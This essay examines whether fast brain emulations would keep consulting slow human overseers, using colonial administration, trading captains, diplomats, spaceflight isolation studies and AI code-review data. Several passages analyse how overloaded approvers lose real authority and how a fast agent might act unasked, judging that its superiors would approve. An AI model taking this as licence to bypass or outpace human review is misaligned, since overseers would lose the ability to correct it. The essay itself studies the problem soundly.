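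Overcoming Bias has Hanson's fuller account of how emulations would choose their speeds. He expects emulations who often talk to one another to run at similar speeds, so speeds would cluster at a few common standards, and he expects those who often talk to humans to run near human speed. This partly supports the pausing objection, since a consultant or a nurse might choose to be slow because her work is with slow people. But he also expects hardware costs to be roughly proportional to speed over a wide range, so an hour of thought would cost about the same at any speed. Slowing an emulation down would save its operator little on each hour of work and would delay the results.

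Hanson also expects managers to run faster than the people they manage, because a faster mind can coordinate more tasks and has the advantage in an argument or negotiation. Staff would speed up temporarily to attend meetings with the boss. In *The Age of Em*, he puts the ratio between neighbouring speed clusters at about eight. Consulting a superior in such a firm would be easier than in a human office. If an employee at S = 1,000 asked a boss at S = 8,000 a question that took the boss a full subjective day to answer, the employee would wait only three subjective hours.

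If humans supervised fast emulations, the slowest people in the organisation would hold the power of approval. Hanson expects emulations to treat speed as a mark of status, which would make slow superiors harder to respect. His forecast assumes competitive markets with little regulation. An organisation that put safety first could arrange things differently, but it would still be competing with others that hadn't.

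An emulation who pauses often also loses touch with her peers. The biochemist does not feel ten one-day pauses, but if her colleagues keep running at S = 1,000, they live through 27 years in that time. When she returns, her friends have decades of experience that she missed, and her skills may be obsolete. Hanson expects jobs to change within a career even for emulations who run steadily below 1,000 times human speed. A conscientious person might accept such a loss once, over a grave decision, but she would be less likely to accept it ten times a year for questions that will probably turn out to be routine.

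### Approval without control

An operator could respond by requiring human approval for every important step. Economists have studied what happens to such a requirement when the approver is overloaded. Aghion and Tirole's *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a company's board but usually have little control over what it does.

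In their model, a subordinate investigates several possible projects and recommends the one he likes best. His superior may investigate too, which takes time and effort. If she learns enough, she chooses the project that is best for her; otherwise she approves his recommendation, because it is likely to be better than one she picked blindly. She has the right to overrule him in both cases, but uses it only when she is informed.

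Suppose the best project is worth 100 to the superior and the subordinate's favourite is worth 90 to her on average. If she has time to investigate everything, she gets 100 each time. But a hundred human reviewers, receiving a million questions a week from a thousand copies at S = 1,000, could study only one question in 250. If they approved the rest unread, the average result would be worth 90.04, so their formal authority over every question would add only 0.04. If they looked at every question instead, they would have about 14 seconds for each.

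Aghion and Tirole find that urgency has a similar effect. When a product will soon be obsolete, each day of investigation takes up a larger share of its useful life, so the superior checks less before she approves. Their example is outside examiners on a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they took no interest until it arrived. A human reviewer who first hears of the biochemist's project when it is complete is in much the same position. By then the biochemist has done a subjective year of work in nine hours of ordinary time.

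They also find that a well-run firm will overload its managers on purpose. A manager with spare time often overrules her subordinates, who then stop trying to find good projects. Giving her too many people to supervise convinces them that she will leave most of them alone. An operator could therefore end up with too few human reviewers for sound management reasons, without any wish to escape oversight.

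The model is about subordinates whose interests differ from the superior's, but an emulation of a decent person may want the same things as the reviewers and be honestly mistaken. The arithmetic also applies to honest mistakes if 90 is the average value of a well-meant proposal. But proposals with that average could still include a rare disaster, and a reviewer who feared one would do better to refuse whatever she hadn't read. She would then keep real authority but block 249 out of 250 proposals, and the operator would soon look for a way to bypass her.

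Something similar is already happening in software, where AI tools write code faster than people can check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company that told its developers to double their output with AI. The share of proposed code changes reviewed by at least one human fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated AI review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. Human reviewers did not get faster, and changes written by AI took about 20 per cent longer than others to get from the first human review to acceptance. The company kept pace by letting more changes skip human review.

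The results didn't obviously get worse. The number of changes that developers later reversed grew 1.4-fold per developer, while the total number of changes grew 1.8-fold, so they reversed a smaller share. However, reversals count only the errors that somebody noticed, and faulty software can usually be repaired, unlike the release of a poison recipe. The evidence also comes from a single company, whose fast workers were AI programs rather than emulated people. The comparison still applies to the humans in charge, who had the authority to insist on human review and relaxed it when it slowed them down.

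*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the same pressure across many organisations, where tired reviewers skim changes or skip them. Developers disagree about the remedy. Some see human deliberation as the bottleneck that keeps AI from delivering its benefits, while others want humans to remain accountable at every step. The company StrongDM has told its AI agents that humans must not review the code.

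### With no rival and no deadline

The case for waiting should be strongest when nobody is competing with the biochemist. Suppose she is the only emulation in the world, no other laboratory is close to her discovery, and her operator doesn't mind leaving the hardware idle. The advice is worth 300 lives and a week's delay loses 14, so she should pause and ask.

Waiting also keeps her questions from overwhelming the reviewers. The estimate that a copy at S = 1,000 needs 25 full-time reviewers assumed that she kept working while she waited. Suppose instead that she stops after every subjective week, or about ten minutes of real time, to ask one question and resumes only when she has the answer. One reviewer who spends an hour on each question would get through about 34 in a 40-hour week, and she would live through about 34 weeks in that time. A single human could supervise her properly, and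 she would still work some 34 times as fast as a person. Her operator would be giving up more than 96 per cent of the speed that the hardware allows, which is easy to do only if no other operators are running their emulations at full speed.

Waiting can be dangerous even without a rival. Sandberg notes that remaining in a risky state may be worse than taking a risk to get out of it. If a pandemic were killing 1,000 people a day whom the method could save, 7,000 would die during a seven-day wait, and the board's advice is worth far less than that. About 42 would die during an hour's telephone call to a well-informed colleague, so if the call was worth even a fifth as much as the board's advice, she should make it and then act. Her secret could also leak while she waited. If it had an even chance of getting out within a year, the chance of a leak during the board's week would be 1.3 per cent,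 and even a leak as deadly as a wrong decision to publish would add only 66 expected deaths. A human scientist with the same discovery would face the same dangers, since none of them depends on how fast the discoverer thinks.

She may also fail to see that she needs advice. If she believes that the board could tell her nothing new, she sets p equal to q, and under the rule she should not ask, however little she would lose by pausing. People at ordinary speed make this mistake too, but at S = 1,000 she makes 82 subjective years of such judgments in one calendar month, unless she stops to ask. A mistake that a careful person makes once in a career could therefore happen within weeks of her being switched on.

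In practice she would seldom know she had no rival, because laboratories tend to keep quiet about dangerous discoveries. With the same invented numbers, waiting would be the worse choice if she thought there was more than about a 6 per cent chance that a rival at S = 1,000 existed. Two careful researchers who each suspected the other could both decide not to consult anyone, although each would gladly have waited if she had known the other would too. Sharing their progress might not help, since public information about the teams' progress increases the danger in the race model that Sandberg cites.

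## How have people acted when their superiors could not be reached in time?

For several centuries, governments and trading companies ran distant territories by letter, and their agents there often had to act before an answer could arrive. The history of these agents, along with experiments on crews shut inside simulated spacecraft, is the closest human evidence on whether people keep consulting when replies are slow. Some of these people waited about as long for a reply as a fast emulation would. *Autoridad y flexibilidad en la burocracia imperial española* (Phelan, 2018), a Spanish translation of a 1960 article, gives one to two years for an exchange of letters between Spain and its colonial officials. An emulation at S = 1,000 would experience one to two years while a human took 9 to 18 hours to reply.

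### I obey but do not carry out

The Council of the Indies, which governed Spain's colonies for the king, knew little about local conditions and often sent the same decree to every colony. Spanish law therefore let senior officials postpone an order that would cause injustice or serious unrest, using the formula "obedezco pero no cumplo" (I obey but do not carry out). An official who used it acknowledged the king's right to command but took responsibility for delaying the order until the king had the same information he did. Phelan traces the formula to the Roman legal idea that a ruler cannot will an injustice, so a harmful order must come from ignorance.

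The official had to justify himself to the Council at once. The Council could then repeat the order or change it. According to Phelan, its new instructions usually reflected the officials' views at least in part. If it repeated the order, the official could use the formula again and hope that the matter would get lost in the bureaucracy.

Phelan's main example comes from Mexico, where an epidemic between 1576 and 1579 killed a large part of the native population. The survivors could not easily grow enough food for the Spanish towns, and there were too few workers for the forced labour system. In 1601 and again in 1609, decrees from Spain called for drastic cuts in the labour required of native people. The viceroys and the high court accepted that the king had good reasons, but they expected the cuts to turn a food shortage into famine in the cities, so they acknowledged the decrees without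 carrying them out. Their decision harmed the labourers whom the king had meant to protect.

Other officials used their distance from the king to defend slavery. Far Outliers (2025), a blog that quotes from a history of the period, describes how in 1682 the high court in Manila cancelled a royal decree freeing slaves. It gave those already freed fifteen days to return to their duties, on pain of a hundred lashes and a year rowing in the galleys. The governor of Chile had resisted emancipation in a defiant letter eight years earlier. The king kept pressing for it, but each new attempt had to cross an ocean. In these cases, officials on the spot were able to ignore a distant superior whose moral judgment was better than theirs.

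The formula also rests on a guess about what the king would want if he were well informed. Such a guess can justify a great deal. Morong Reyes, in *Resistance as a service to restore good government*, studies armed resistance in the Spanish kingdoms that could count as a service to the king because it showed him that his officials were governing badly. The emulated biochemist would be reasoning the same way if she published her method because she was sure the safety board would approve once it understood.

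Spain's main protection was to review officials' actions afterwards. When a royal appointee other than a clergyman left office, a judge held a public inquiry, the residencia, to hear complaints against the official. The judge could fine him, take his property or imprison him. The crown could also order a secret investigation, the visita, while an official was still in post. Judges, treasury officials, bishops, and rich and educated colonists all wrote directly to the Council, so the crown did not have to depend on the viceroy's own account. It kept these channels open because it distrusted its agents.

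Opinions differ on how well the inquiries worked. One viceroy of Peru compared them to gusts of wind in a street, which stir up dust and rubbish and make everybody cover their heads. Phelan replies that this was the view of the people under inspection, and that officials never forgot an inquiry might come. He also notes that Spain often altered the sentences, which suggests that some judges were biased or some of the accused had friends at court.

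Phelan offers his account as a hypothesis to test and does not count how often officials used the formula. Not Even Past's *The King's Living Image*, a review of a later book on colonial Mexico, calls the idea that officials had wide discretion a common "trope" about Spanish rule, so their freedom may be easy to exaggerate. If Phelan is broadly right, though, the delay led officials to stop asking for permission first, but they still had to explain themselves and could lose their careers if the explanation failed.

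### Captains who stayed in the East

Captains of the English East India Company deferred less to their directors, who were six to eight months away in London. Erikson and Bearman (2006), in *Malfeasance and the Foundations for Global Trade*, used logs, journals and ledgers covering 4,572 voyages between 1601 and 1833 to reconstruct the routes of the company's ships. By 1680 the company had given up trading between Asian ports. It wanted its ships to collect goods its agents had ready and sail home after about six months in the East. Many captains stayed longer and used the company's ships to trade from port to port for their own profit.

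The directors knew about this private trade and tried to stop it by making officers swear an oath and put up a bond of hundreds of pounds. Edward Barlow, a first mate who took the oath in 1682 and later traded privately himself, left others to judge by their own consciences how they had kept it. Erikson told Columbia Magazine that by 1620 the company was dismissing and fining captains it caught. But a report of misconduct took months to reach London, and the ships' officers who carried the news could agree among themselves what to say.

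Since captains did not write down their offences, Erikson and Bearman had to infer them. They counted a voyage as private trade if the ship stayed in the East longer than the average for its season and also returned to a port it had already visited, leaving out simple trips back and forth between two ports. Of 1,070 voyages between 1680 and 1764, 288 (27 per cent) met this test. Some of these captains may have had innocent reasons, such as bad weather, but the results suggest that most did not, because, newcomers aside, the captains who knew the East best were the most likely to meet the test. Captains who knew one of the regions on their route met it on 18 per cent of voyages, and those who knew four or more did so on 66 per cent, though this last group made only 41 voyages. Newcomers met it on 26 per cent, probably because they often missed the sailing season by mistake.

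Captains could disobey because they were far away, and the company itself gave them much of their reason to. To keep its officers content, it let them fill a good part of the hold with their own goods when they sailed between Asian ports, so they earned more by delaying. Private owners leased the ships to the company and sold the captaincies, which made it hard to remove bad captains. The company regained control in the late eighteenth century. It had become richer and more powerful in India, it reformed the sale of captaincies in the 1780s, and growing competition had made private trade less profitable. This happened decades before the telegraph, when letters still took months, so better incentives and firmer authority could restore obedience without faster communication.

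The captains' disobedience also did some good by linking markets that had little contact with one another. When Erikson and Bearman removed the private voyages from their maps for 1712, 1720 and 1728, the company's trade in the East split into two unconnected parts. They argue that these links helped make the company the leading commercial power in the region. Nobody had planned this, and the directors mainly saw the cost, since charges for returning leased ships late may have reached 36 per cent of profits in some seasons.

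The Dutch East India Company tried to solve the same problem by placing a headquarters in Batavia, now Jakarta, where superiors could answer much sooner. This gave the company firmer control, but supervisors close enough to answer quickly may develop local interests of their own. The authorities in Batavia focused on protecting the income they already had and failed to open direct trade with China.

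The captains are a poor model for a conscientious biochemist, because they knew what their superiors wanted and ignored it for money. They matter to the safety argument because they were ordinary officers who had sworn an oath, and they seem to have broken it on more than a quarter of their voyages.

### Diplomats before and after the telegraph

The telegraph lets us compare how people did the same job with slow and fast communication. Nicholls (2009), in *The Impact of the Telegraph on Anglo-Japanese Diplomacy during the Nineteenth Century*, examined three ministers who headed Britain's diplomatic mission in Japan. When Rutherford Alcock arrived in 1859, sending a letter to London and getting an answer took more than four months. After a telegraph cable reached Japan in 1871, a minister could in theory get an answer within hours.

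Alcock had standing instructions to protect British trade and to avoid a quarrel with Japan. In 1863 a powerful Japanese clan closed an important strait to foreign ships, and he could no longer do both. He organised a fleet from several countries to destroy the clan's guns. The Foreign Secretary, Lord Russell, learned of the plan in August 1864, recalled Alcock to explain himself, and a few days later warned him against using force. Neither letter had reached Alcock when the fleet attacked in September. Russell read Alcock's report in late November, decided he had been right, and wrote to tell him so. By then Alcock had received the recall, and he sailed for London before the approval arrived. The government welcomed him as a hero and promoted him to a post in Beijing.

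Alcock still thought of himself as a loyal servant. In a last letter from Japan, he wrote that he would rather be blamed for departing from instructions written in ignorance than fail by following them blindly. He deferred to what he took to be his government's aims and submitted to its judgment afterwards. He turned out to have judged those aims correctly, but someone who trusts his own reading of his superiors' aims may not always do so.

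Alcock's successor, Harry Parkes, had the telegraph. In July 1875 Parkes became convinced that Russia and Japan were about to attack Korea, and he telegraphed London to urge the navy to occupy a Korean harbour immediately. The Foreign Office asked its diplomats in Berlin and St Petersburg, who had heard nothing of the kind, and told him to drop the plan. In one exchange of telegrams, London gave Parkes information he could not have found in Tokyo, corrected his reasoning and refused him permission. Nicholls thinks Parkes would probably have acted alone without the cable, having helped to start a war as a consul in China. That is a judgment about Parkes's character, but the letters that failed to reach Alcock in time show how little London could have done to stop him.

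In most other matters, the cable changed less than one would expect. Telegrams were expensive, clerks garbled them, and few people in London knew enough about Japan to give useful orders. Even in the late 1890s, when the telegraph was part of everyday work, the minister Ernest Satow asked for guidance and got very little. He sent the Prime Minister, Lord Salisbury, 78 semi-official letters, and Salisbury's secretary had to assure Satow that the lack of replies did not mean a lack of interest. London took charge of policy towards Japan only when it wanted an alliance, which it signed in 1902. An overloaded human reviewer could similarly leave an emulation without advice, even if messages travelled instantly.

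Historians disagree about how much independence diplomats elsewhere lost to the telegraph. Nickles (2003), in *Under the Wire*, connects the telegraph with the growing power of foreign ministries at home. Nicholls reads him as concluding that it devastated the independence of diplomats abroad, but a short Publishers Weekly review of *Under the Wire* reports his view that it did not always take their autonomy away. Steury (2004), a historian at the CIA, suspects in a longer review of the book that the limits were "more apparent and annoying than real", since governments still thought twice before overruling a senior ambassador. Lord Palmerston is said to have greeted his first diplomatic telegram as "the end of diplomacy", but Spokojny (2023), in *Delegated Diplomacy*, remarks that this prediction never entirely came true.

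Expectations of diplomats did change. In a handbook written after he left Japan, Satow explained that envoys had once been free to interpret their instructions in an emergency, but that an envoy who could telegraph ought to ask for new ones. The freedom had depended on the lack of a quick answer. An emulation who speeds up goes from having quick answers to waiting a long time for them, as Alcock did, so she could claim his freedom with some justice. But she needs a better excuse than he did, because she can slow down or pause until an answer comes, which would not have helped Alcock while the strait stayed closed.

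### Crews that reported fewer problems

Space researchers study much shorter delays, but they can measure how people communicate day by day. They want to know how a crew will behave on the way to Mars. A message may take almost 20 minutes each way, according to *Spaceflight human optimization and performance*, a 2026 review. The crew would then have to deal with sudden emergencies without help from Earth.

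Researchers at Moscow's Institute of Biomedical Problems simulate space missions by shutting volunteers in sealed chambers. In *External Communication of Autonomous Crews Under Simulation of Interplanetary Missions*, Supolkina, Yusupova and colleagues (2021) studied two of these simulations, SIRIUS-17 and SIRIUS-19, each with three women and three men. The first lasted only 17 days, so most of the results come from the second, a simulated 120-day flight to the Moon. From day 11 to day 108, every message between the crew and mission control took five minutes to arrive. In the first and last ten days, the crew could telephone without delay.

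Supolkina and colleagues counted the crew's messages and coded what the crew said in them. Video messages fell from 200 in the first week to 115 to 120 a week near the end, and statements about problems, requests and time pressure became significantly rarer. The crew sent only 145 written messages in four months, while mission control sent 1,035, most of them formal instructions. Mission control kept giving orders while learning less about how things were going.

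The most informative result is that the crew and mission control did not go back to talking as often once fast communication was restored. In the first ten days, they spoke by telephone 320 times, for 11 hours in total. In the last ten days, when the telephone was back and nobody had to wait for an answer, they spoke 34 times, for 77 minutes. The average call was about as long as before, but there were almost 90 per cent fewer calls. The crew may have had fewer questions by then, because they had learned their tasks.

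Supolkina and colleagues call this withdrawal "detachment" and a crew's growing reliance on itself "autonomization". They had seen both in Mars-500, an earlier and longer simulation with an all-male crew in the same chambers. That crew told mission control less and less about its needs and problems and made more decisions based on its own knowledge, values and goals. Mission control sometimes could not make good decisions because it did not know what was happening inside. The crew came to trust mission control less because it could not get an opinion confirmed quickly. Both sides began to act on guesses about each other and became more dissatisfied.

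The Mars-500 crew's growing independence was partly healthy. They had found that they could solve problems by themselves without harming the mission, so after three months they had less need to ask for advice. But a serious mistake can go uncorrected if the crew doesn't report the problem to mission control. If the emulated biochemist solved a hundred small problems without advice, she would have good reason to trust herself with the next small one. She might also trust herself with the decision to publish, even though her successes had not prepared her for it.

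In both simulations, contact with mission control rose again for a time when the crew practised a landing, the most important event of the mission. This result is more encouraging for the idea that people ask when a situation seems unusual. A landing also requires more reporting than a routine day, so the increase does not prove that the crew wanted advice. It does show that a crew that had become used to managing alone could still resume contact.

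SIRIUS-19 also measured the crew's cohesion, based on whom members preferred to work with. It rose from 0.56 on day 18 to 0.67 on day 36 and stayed there, though the same measure for leisure time fell from 0.78 to 0.56. Crew members came to describe one another as more similar to themselves, and their styles of communication became more alike. The people they could consult most easily were therefore becoming more like them, at least in their own eyes, and so less useful as independent critics.

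These studies cannot show that the delay caused the changes. No second crew spent 120 days in the chambers without the delay, and isolation, boredom and tiredness may have had similar effects. Six people are also too few for firm conclusions, as Supolkina and colleagues say. All the volunteers knew they were in Moscow and that help was on the other side of the wall.

A randomised experiment isolates the effect of delay much better, though on a far simpler task. In *Communication delay increases procedure time and instructor task load during simulated suturing*, Yeam, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) had remote instructors teach novices to stitch a wound, either almost in real time or with a four-second delay. With the delay, novices took longer over five stitches, although the difference had shrunk by the fifth, and instructors reported a heavier mental workload. The quality of the stitches did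 not differ between the groups, so the short delay did not appear to make the advice useless, at least for novices who had every reason to listen.

Longer delays can change what remote advisers try to do. *Tactical Scientific Decision-Making during Crewed Astrobiology Mars Missions* describes simulated Mars fieldwork in which remote scientists advised a crew collecting samples. With a delay of five minutes each way, the scientists' decisions were more "frantic" because they felt connected to the crew and tried to steer it directly. With a delay of 15 minutes each way, they had less chance to influence the crew, even though their deadlines came earlier. The planners had allowed 30 minutes for the search at each site, roughly the time a message and its reply would take. That schedule kept the scientists involved, but only in decisions the planners had foreseen.

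People who work on long space missions, interviewed for *Multiteam Systems in Long Duration Exploration Missions*, predicted that crews and the ground would misunderstand each other more as communication delays grew. Some wanted to train both sides to raise a "yellow flag" when they noticed a misunderstanding. No crew has yet flown far enough from Earth to test these predictions.

### Where the comparison breaks down

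The table converts each wait into the human reply time that would feel equally long to an emulation who kept running.

| Who waited | Message and reply | Same wait at S = 5 | Same wait at S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish colonial officials | 1 to 2 years | 2.4 to 4.8 months | 9 to 18 hours |
| East India Company captains | 12 to 16 months | 2.4 to 3.2 months | 9 to 12 hours |
| British minister in Japan, 1860s | Over 4 months | Over 24 days | About 3 hours |
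| SIRIUS-19 crew | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 0.6 seconds |

The space experiments are therefore relevant mainly to slow emulations. At S = 5, a human who answers within two minutes makes the emulation wait as long as the delay in the simulated flight to the Moon. At S = 1,000, the human would have to answer in about half a second to match that delay, which nobody can do. The letters of the Spanish empire are a closer match for S = 1,000, but only if humans answer overnight. The safety board's seven days would be nineteen years for an emulation who keeps running, about ten times as long as the slowest exchange Phelan describes.

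Besides the length of the wait, the cases differ in how much time each side lives through. A colonial official and his superiors aged at the same rate. If the Council took two years to answer, its members had also lived through those two years and had heard from other colonies in the meantime. The biochemist who keeps running until the board answers will have changed a great deal, while the people who wrote the answer are a week older, so she may reasonably feel that they are replying to someone she used to be.

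Officials and captains also expected to go home, where they hoped for promotion, a pension or a good name and knew they might face an inquiry or dismissal. An emulation on a five-year posting at S = 1,000 would finish it in less than two calendar days, before a human judge had read the first complaint. Her operator could still punish her by switching her off or slowing her down. If he noticed a breach and acted within one calendar day, she would have had almost three subjective years to profit from it, a delay similar to those the East India Company's captains had. But she might care little about her reputation among humans if all her colleagues were emulations.

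The emulation would be better placed than any of these people in another respect. People in Mexico kept going hungry while a letter crossed the Atlantic, so an official who waited two years for advice might have caused a famine. If the emulation's crisis is in the outside world, it advances by only the seven calendar days that the board needs.

Hanson doubts that delay alone would split fast minds into separate cultures. In Overcoming Bias' *Henson On Ems*, he discusses a forecast by the engineer Keith Henson, who expects emulations running at a million times human speed to form separate cultures, each within a sphere about 300 metres in radius. Beyond that distance, conversations would have pauses of more than two subjective seconds. Hanson answers that people had integrated cultures when messages took weeks, and that many different cultures survive today even though people can talk across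 the world almost instantly. He concludes that emulations might keep some activities within the range of easy conversation and still have important dealings over much greater distances.

The history of the Spanish empire supports his point and extends it from weeks to years. By Phelan's account, the empire stayed stable for three centuries without relying heavily on soldiers. He gives most of the credit to the church and the royal bureaucracy, not to letters. Men born in Spain held nearly all the bureaucracy's posts, so Spain kept sending out people who had grown up with its customs and hoped to do well by its standards. Humans could renew a society of emulations in the same way only by scanning more people, and a newcomer running at S = 1,000 would soon have spent years in that society.

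## Could extra thinking time make up for missing advice?

An emulation who keeps running while she waits for advice has far more time to think than the humans preparing it, whereas a viceroy in Mexico waiting for a letter from Spain had no more time than the people writing it. At S = 1,000, the safety board's seven days would be nineteen subjective years for the biochemist, in which she could check her argument, read everything published on the subject and imagine what the board might object to. If that helped her as much as the board's reply would, slow humans would matter much less to her safety.

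### Four thousand years of safety work

Salamon uses this extra time as an argument for emulation. She and Shulman start from the race to build the nuclear bomb, which by her account the United States led by four years. Suppose the leader in a race to build advanced AI had a similar lead, achieved emulation first, and had enough hardware to run its emulations at S = 1,000. Its emulated researchers would then have 4,000 subjective years to design safety measures before anyone caught up.

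She also expects emulated researchers to find it easier to keep track of the AI programs they experiment with. For biological researchers, each generation of chips makes those programs faster. Emulations run on chips too, so they would speed up along with the programs. But experiments would seem slow to them. A program that takes one calendar day to train would keep a researcher at S = 1,000 waiting 2.7 subjective years.

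The 4,000-year figure depends on hardware that nobody has. At S = 5, roughly the fastest a detailed emulation could run on present chips, a four-year lead gives each researcher 20 subjective years. That is still a generous amount of time, but only about the length of a career.

Speeding up researchers during a lead also multiplies their thinking time, but not the advice they can get. Four calendar years contain about 1,460 days, so a human adviser who takes a day over each question can answer at most 1,460 in a row, whether the researchers live through 20 years or 4,000. But the lead does leave them time to wait for advice. If the researchers at S = 1,000 paused for a hundred seven-day reviews, one after another, they would use up 700 days and still have more than 2,000 subjective years left. Salamon and Shulman's argument therefore gives the leader in a race a good reason to consult people,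 but it doesn't help the biochemist if a fast rival is close behind her.

### A goal defined by long reflection

The AI researcher Paul Christiano took the idea of replacing advice with thought much further in *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), where he proposed giving an AI a goal that depends on what a particular person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. "Indirect normativity" is Bostrom's term for specifying a way of finding out what is valuable instead of a list of values. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* gives a compact version, in which the value of a possible world w, written U(w), is how good I would judge w to be after an idealised process of reflection.

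Christiano's definition has two main parts, H and T. H is a mathematical model of one person's brain, which the AI's builders would define as the model that best explains detailed scans of that brain. T is an imaginary computer with unlimited power. The definition then describes what would happen if the person could use T for as long as she liked. She could make herself pleasant surroundings, emulate other people or copy herself for company, and work out with them what the AI should do. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) describes a simple version in which she finally produces a rule for scoring outcomes, and the AI tries to score as highly as it can. In Christiano's own version, she would probably produce a single number, which she could set higher or lower according to how the AI behaves.

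Nobody would ever run this process. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares it to defining n as the number of primes below 2 to the power 2¹⁰⁰, which is an exact definition even though nobody can compute n. The AI would have to reason about the outcome instead, much as people can predict, without waiting centuries, that a thoughtful person would condemn torture. Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think he had solved the problem of controlling AI.

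In the proposal, long reflection replaces almost all outside advice. Readers of *formalizing value extrapolation*, Christiano's summary on the forum LessWrong, doubted that a person could bear this. One asked him to imagine being kidnapped and shut in a box for life to decide whether to cure a man of cancer. This reader suggested that after ten years he might be mentally ill, or give the wrong answer out of spite. Christiano replied that the person in his proposal would have company and comfort. Another reader objected that the person would first have to create that company, organise it, and keep everyone's values from drifting, including their own, which would be "far too hard for one person".

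A third reader suggested giving the reflecting person no input at all, so that the AI could not influence her, but this would also keep out news and criticism. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that somebody has to choose whose brain to use, in what surroundings and for how long, and that each choice may change the answer. Even whether the model gets hungry matters, since hunger makes people less charitable but also helps them understand suffering.

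Christiano later preferred deliberation by actual humans. The AI would keep them safe, let them deliberate however they wanted, preserve their options in the meantime, and then do what they decided. He expected such an AI to be safer and easier to build than one that reasons about an imaginary person. But an AI that operates among the people deliberating can interfere with them, so they need a way to detect tampering.

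He suggested asking people at short intervals how much of what they value was lost when they became who they are now, then multiplying together the fractions that remain. Changes they welcomed would not count as losses. By this measure, very long reflection could be dangerous for an emulation. If she lost 0.1 per cent of what she values each subjective year, an invented figure, she would keep 96 per cent after 40 years and less than 2 per cent after 4,000.

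### What she can work out and what she has to be told

With extra time, the biochemist could find out for herself some of what she would otherwise learn from other people. She could calculate which proteins would be most dangerous, learn enough engineering to judge whether a cheap instrument could do the work of an expensive one, and read every screening policy that protein manufacturers have published. A busy human scientist would ask specialists instead, because she has no time to become one. At S = 1,000, the biochemist could spend a subjective year on each task and finish all three in just over a calendar day.

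She can't discover by thought whether the manufacturers' staff follow the policies, though a ten-minute telephone call to a manufacturer could settle that. Nor can she discover by thought whether another laboratory has secretly found the same method. She might improve her estimate, for example by working out which laboratories have the skill and equipment. But if everything she has read is consistent both with a rival existing and with there being none, she can't determine which is true by thinking longer.

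She also needs facts from experiments, which she can't speed up. Some laboratory bacteria take about 20 minutes to divide, which is two subjective weeks at S = 1,000. She could plan a better experiment than a slower scientist would, but she couldn't get the result by reasoning.

*The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation* explores these limits using a sealed room from a Japanese cartoon, in which a year passes for every day outside. Researchers could bring a library into the room, but a project could stall over a missing detail that a single email would otherwise supply. Even reviewing other people's studies would be hard, because published papers often leave out numbers that a reviewer has to request from their authors. The essay concludes that such a room would have surprisingly few uses. It then argues that emulations would escape most of these problems, mainly because they could stay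 in contact with the outside world.

### Thinking again or asking someone else

More time should help a careful person catch slips. The biochemist could put her argument away for a subjective month, less than an hour of calendar time, and come back to it fresh. When estimating a quantity, one person can also get part of the benefit of asking a group by averaging several of her own guesses. A misunderstanding of the problem is harder to fix this way, because she is likely to still have it when she returns.

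Psychologists have studied errors of this kind with the Wason selection task, which uses four cards with a letter on one side and a number on the other. The visible sides are D, F, 3 and 7, and people must choose which cards to turn over to test the rule that a card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other. The right answer is D and 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose D, but they are much more likely to add the 3 than the 7, although nothing behind the 3 could break the rule. *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* recounts that very few people got the whole answer right even after Wason warned them against this mistake and gave them examples.

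Groups do much better. In Moshman and Geil's 1998 study, about 9 per cent of people working alone solved the task, and later papers give the study's figure for groups as 70 or 75 per cent. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* lists two later comparisons. Maciejovsky and Budescu (2007) found 9 per cent of individuals and 50 per cent of groups correct, and Mercier and colleagues (2016) found 20 and 63 per cent. Most of these experiments used Western participants, but Boku, Yama and Mercier (2018) also found an advantage for groups in Japan.

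The groups did more than adopt an answer that one member already had. If 9 per cent of people can solve the puzzle alone, even a group of six has only a 43 per cent chance of including one of them. Chat records show how groups do better than that. *DeliData* (2021), a collection by Karadzhov, Stafford and Vlachos, contains 500 discussions in which people tried the task alone and then talked in small groups. About 11 per cent got it fully right alone. According to *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024), 64 per cent of the groups improved after talking. In 44 per cent of the groups where somebody finished with the right answer, nobody had started with it. A referee may therefore be able to help the biochemist find an error without knowing the answer in advance.

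None of these results directly compares the help of other people with extra time. Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, came closer with a question about climate change. They told 141 staff and students at an Australian university that people emit carbon dioxide twice as fast as oceans and plants absorb it, then asked which of four graphs of future emissions would stop the amount in the air from rising. Emissions have to fall until they equal absorption, because the amount in the air keeps rising while they exceed it, as a bath keeps filling while water runs in faster than it drains. Many people instead choose a graph in which emissions level off.

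Everyone first answered alone. Some participants then had ten minutes to reconsider by themselves, while others had the same time to chat online in pairs or groups of four. Success rates rose markedly after discussion, and groups did better than individuals. Discussion seems to have helped by exposing some members' faulty reasoning, though in some groups the right answer may simply have spread from a member who already had it. In earlier studies, between 6 and 44 per cent of people got the task right. If the true figure were 40 per cent, a group of four would have an 87 per cent chance of including at least one person with the right answer, though the others would still have to recognise it.

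Xie and colleagues tested ten minutes of reflection with only 21 people, whereas the biochemist would have years. She could also study instead of just rechecking her answer. Xie and colleagues note that a university course on how such systems behave improved performance on the climate task more than most brief interventions did. Training in how to reason can also help someone working alone. In *Training People to Think in Opposites Facilitates the Falsification Process*, individuals did better on another of Wason's puzzles after training in looking for opposites, and 57 per cent found the hidden rule at their first attempt. In an earlier experiment with a different task, a prompt to look for opposites helped only small groups.

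The biochemist could apply this method on a scale no human could match. She could list a hundred assumptions behind her decision and spend a subjective month on each, trying to prove it wrong, in about three calendar days. She would probably find the cheap substitute if "misuse requires the expensive instrument" were on the list, but the extra time would not help if that assumption seemed so obvious that she never wrote it down.

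Another person may challenge it simply because he doesn't share her hopes. *Due deference to denialism* points out that people examine claims they want to reject much more carefully than those they want to accept. It draws on Mercier and Sperber's theory that this weakness in a lone thinker can become a strength in a group, where people attack each other's arguments. The biochemist could try to play her own opponent, or simulate one, but a simulated discussion may not contain the disagreement she needs. *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (2026) reports one such failure by AI programs replaying the DeliData discussions.

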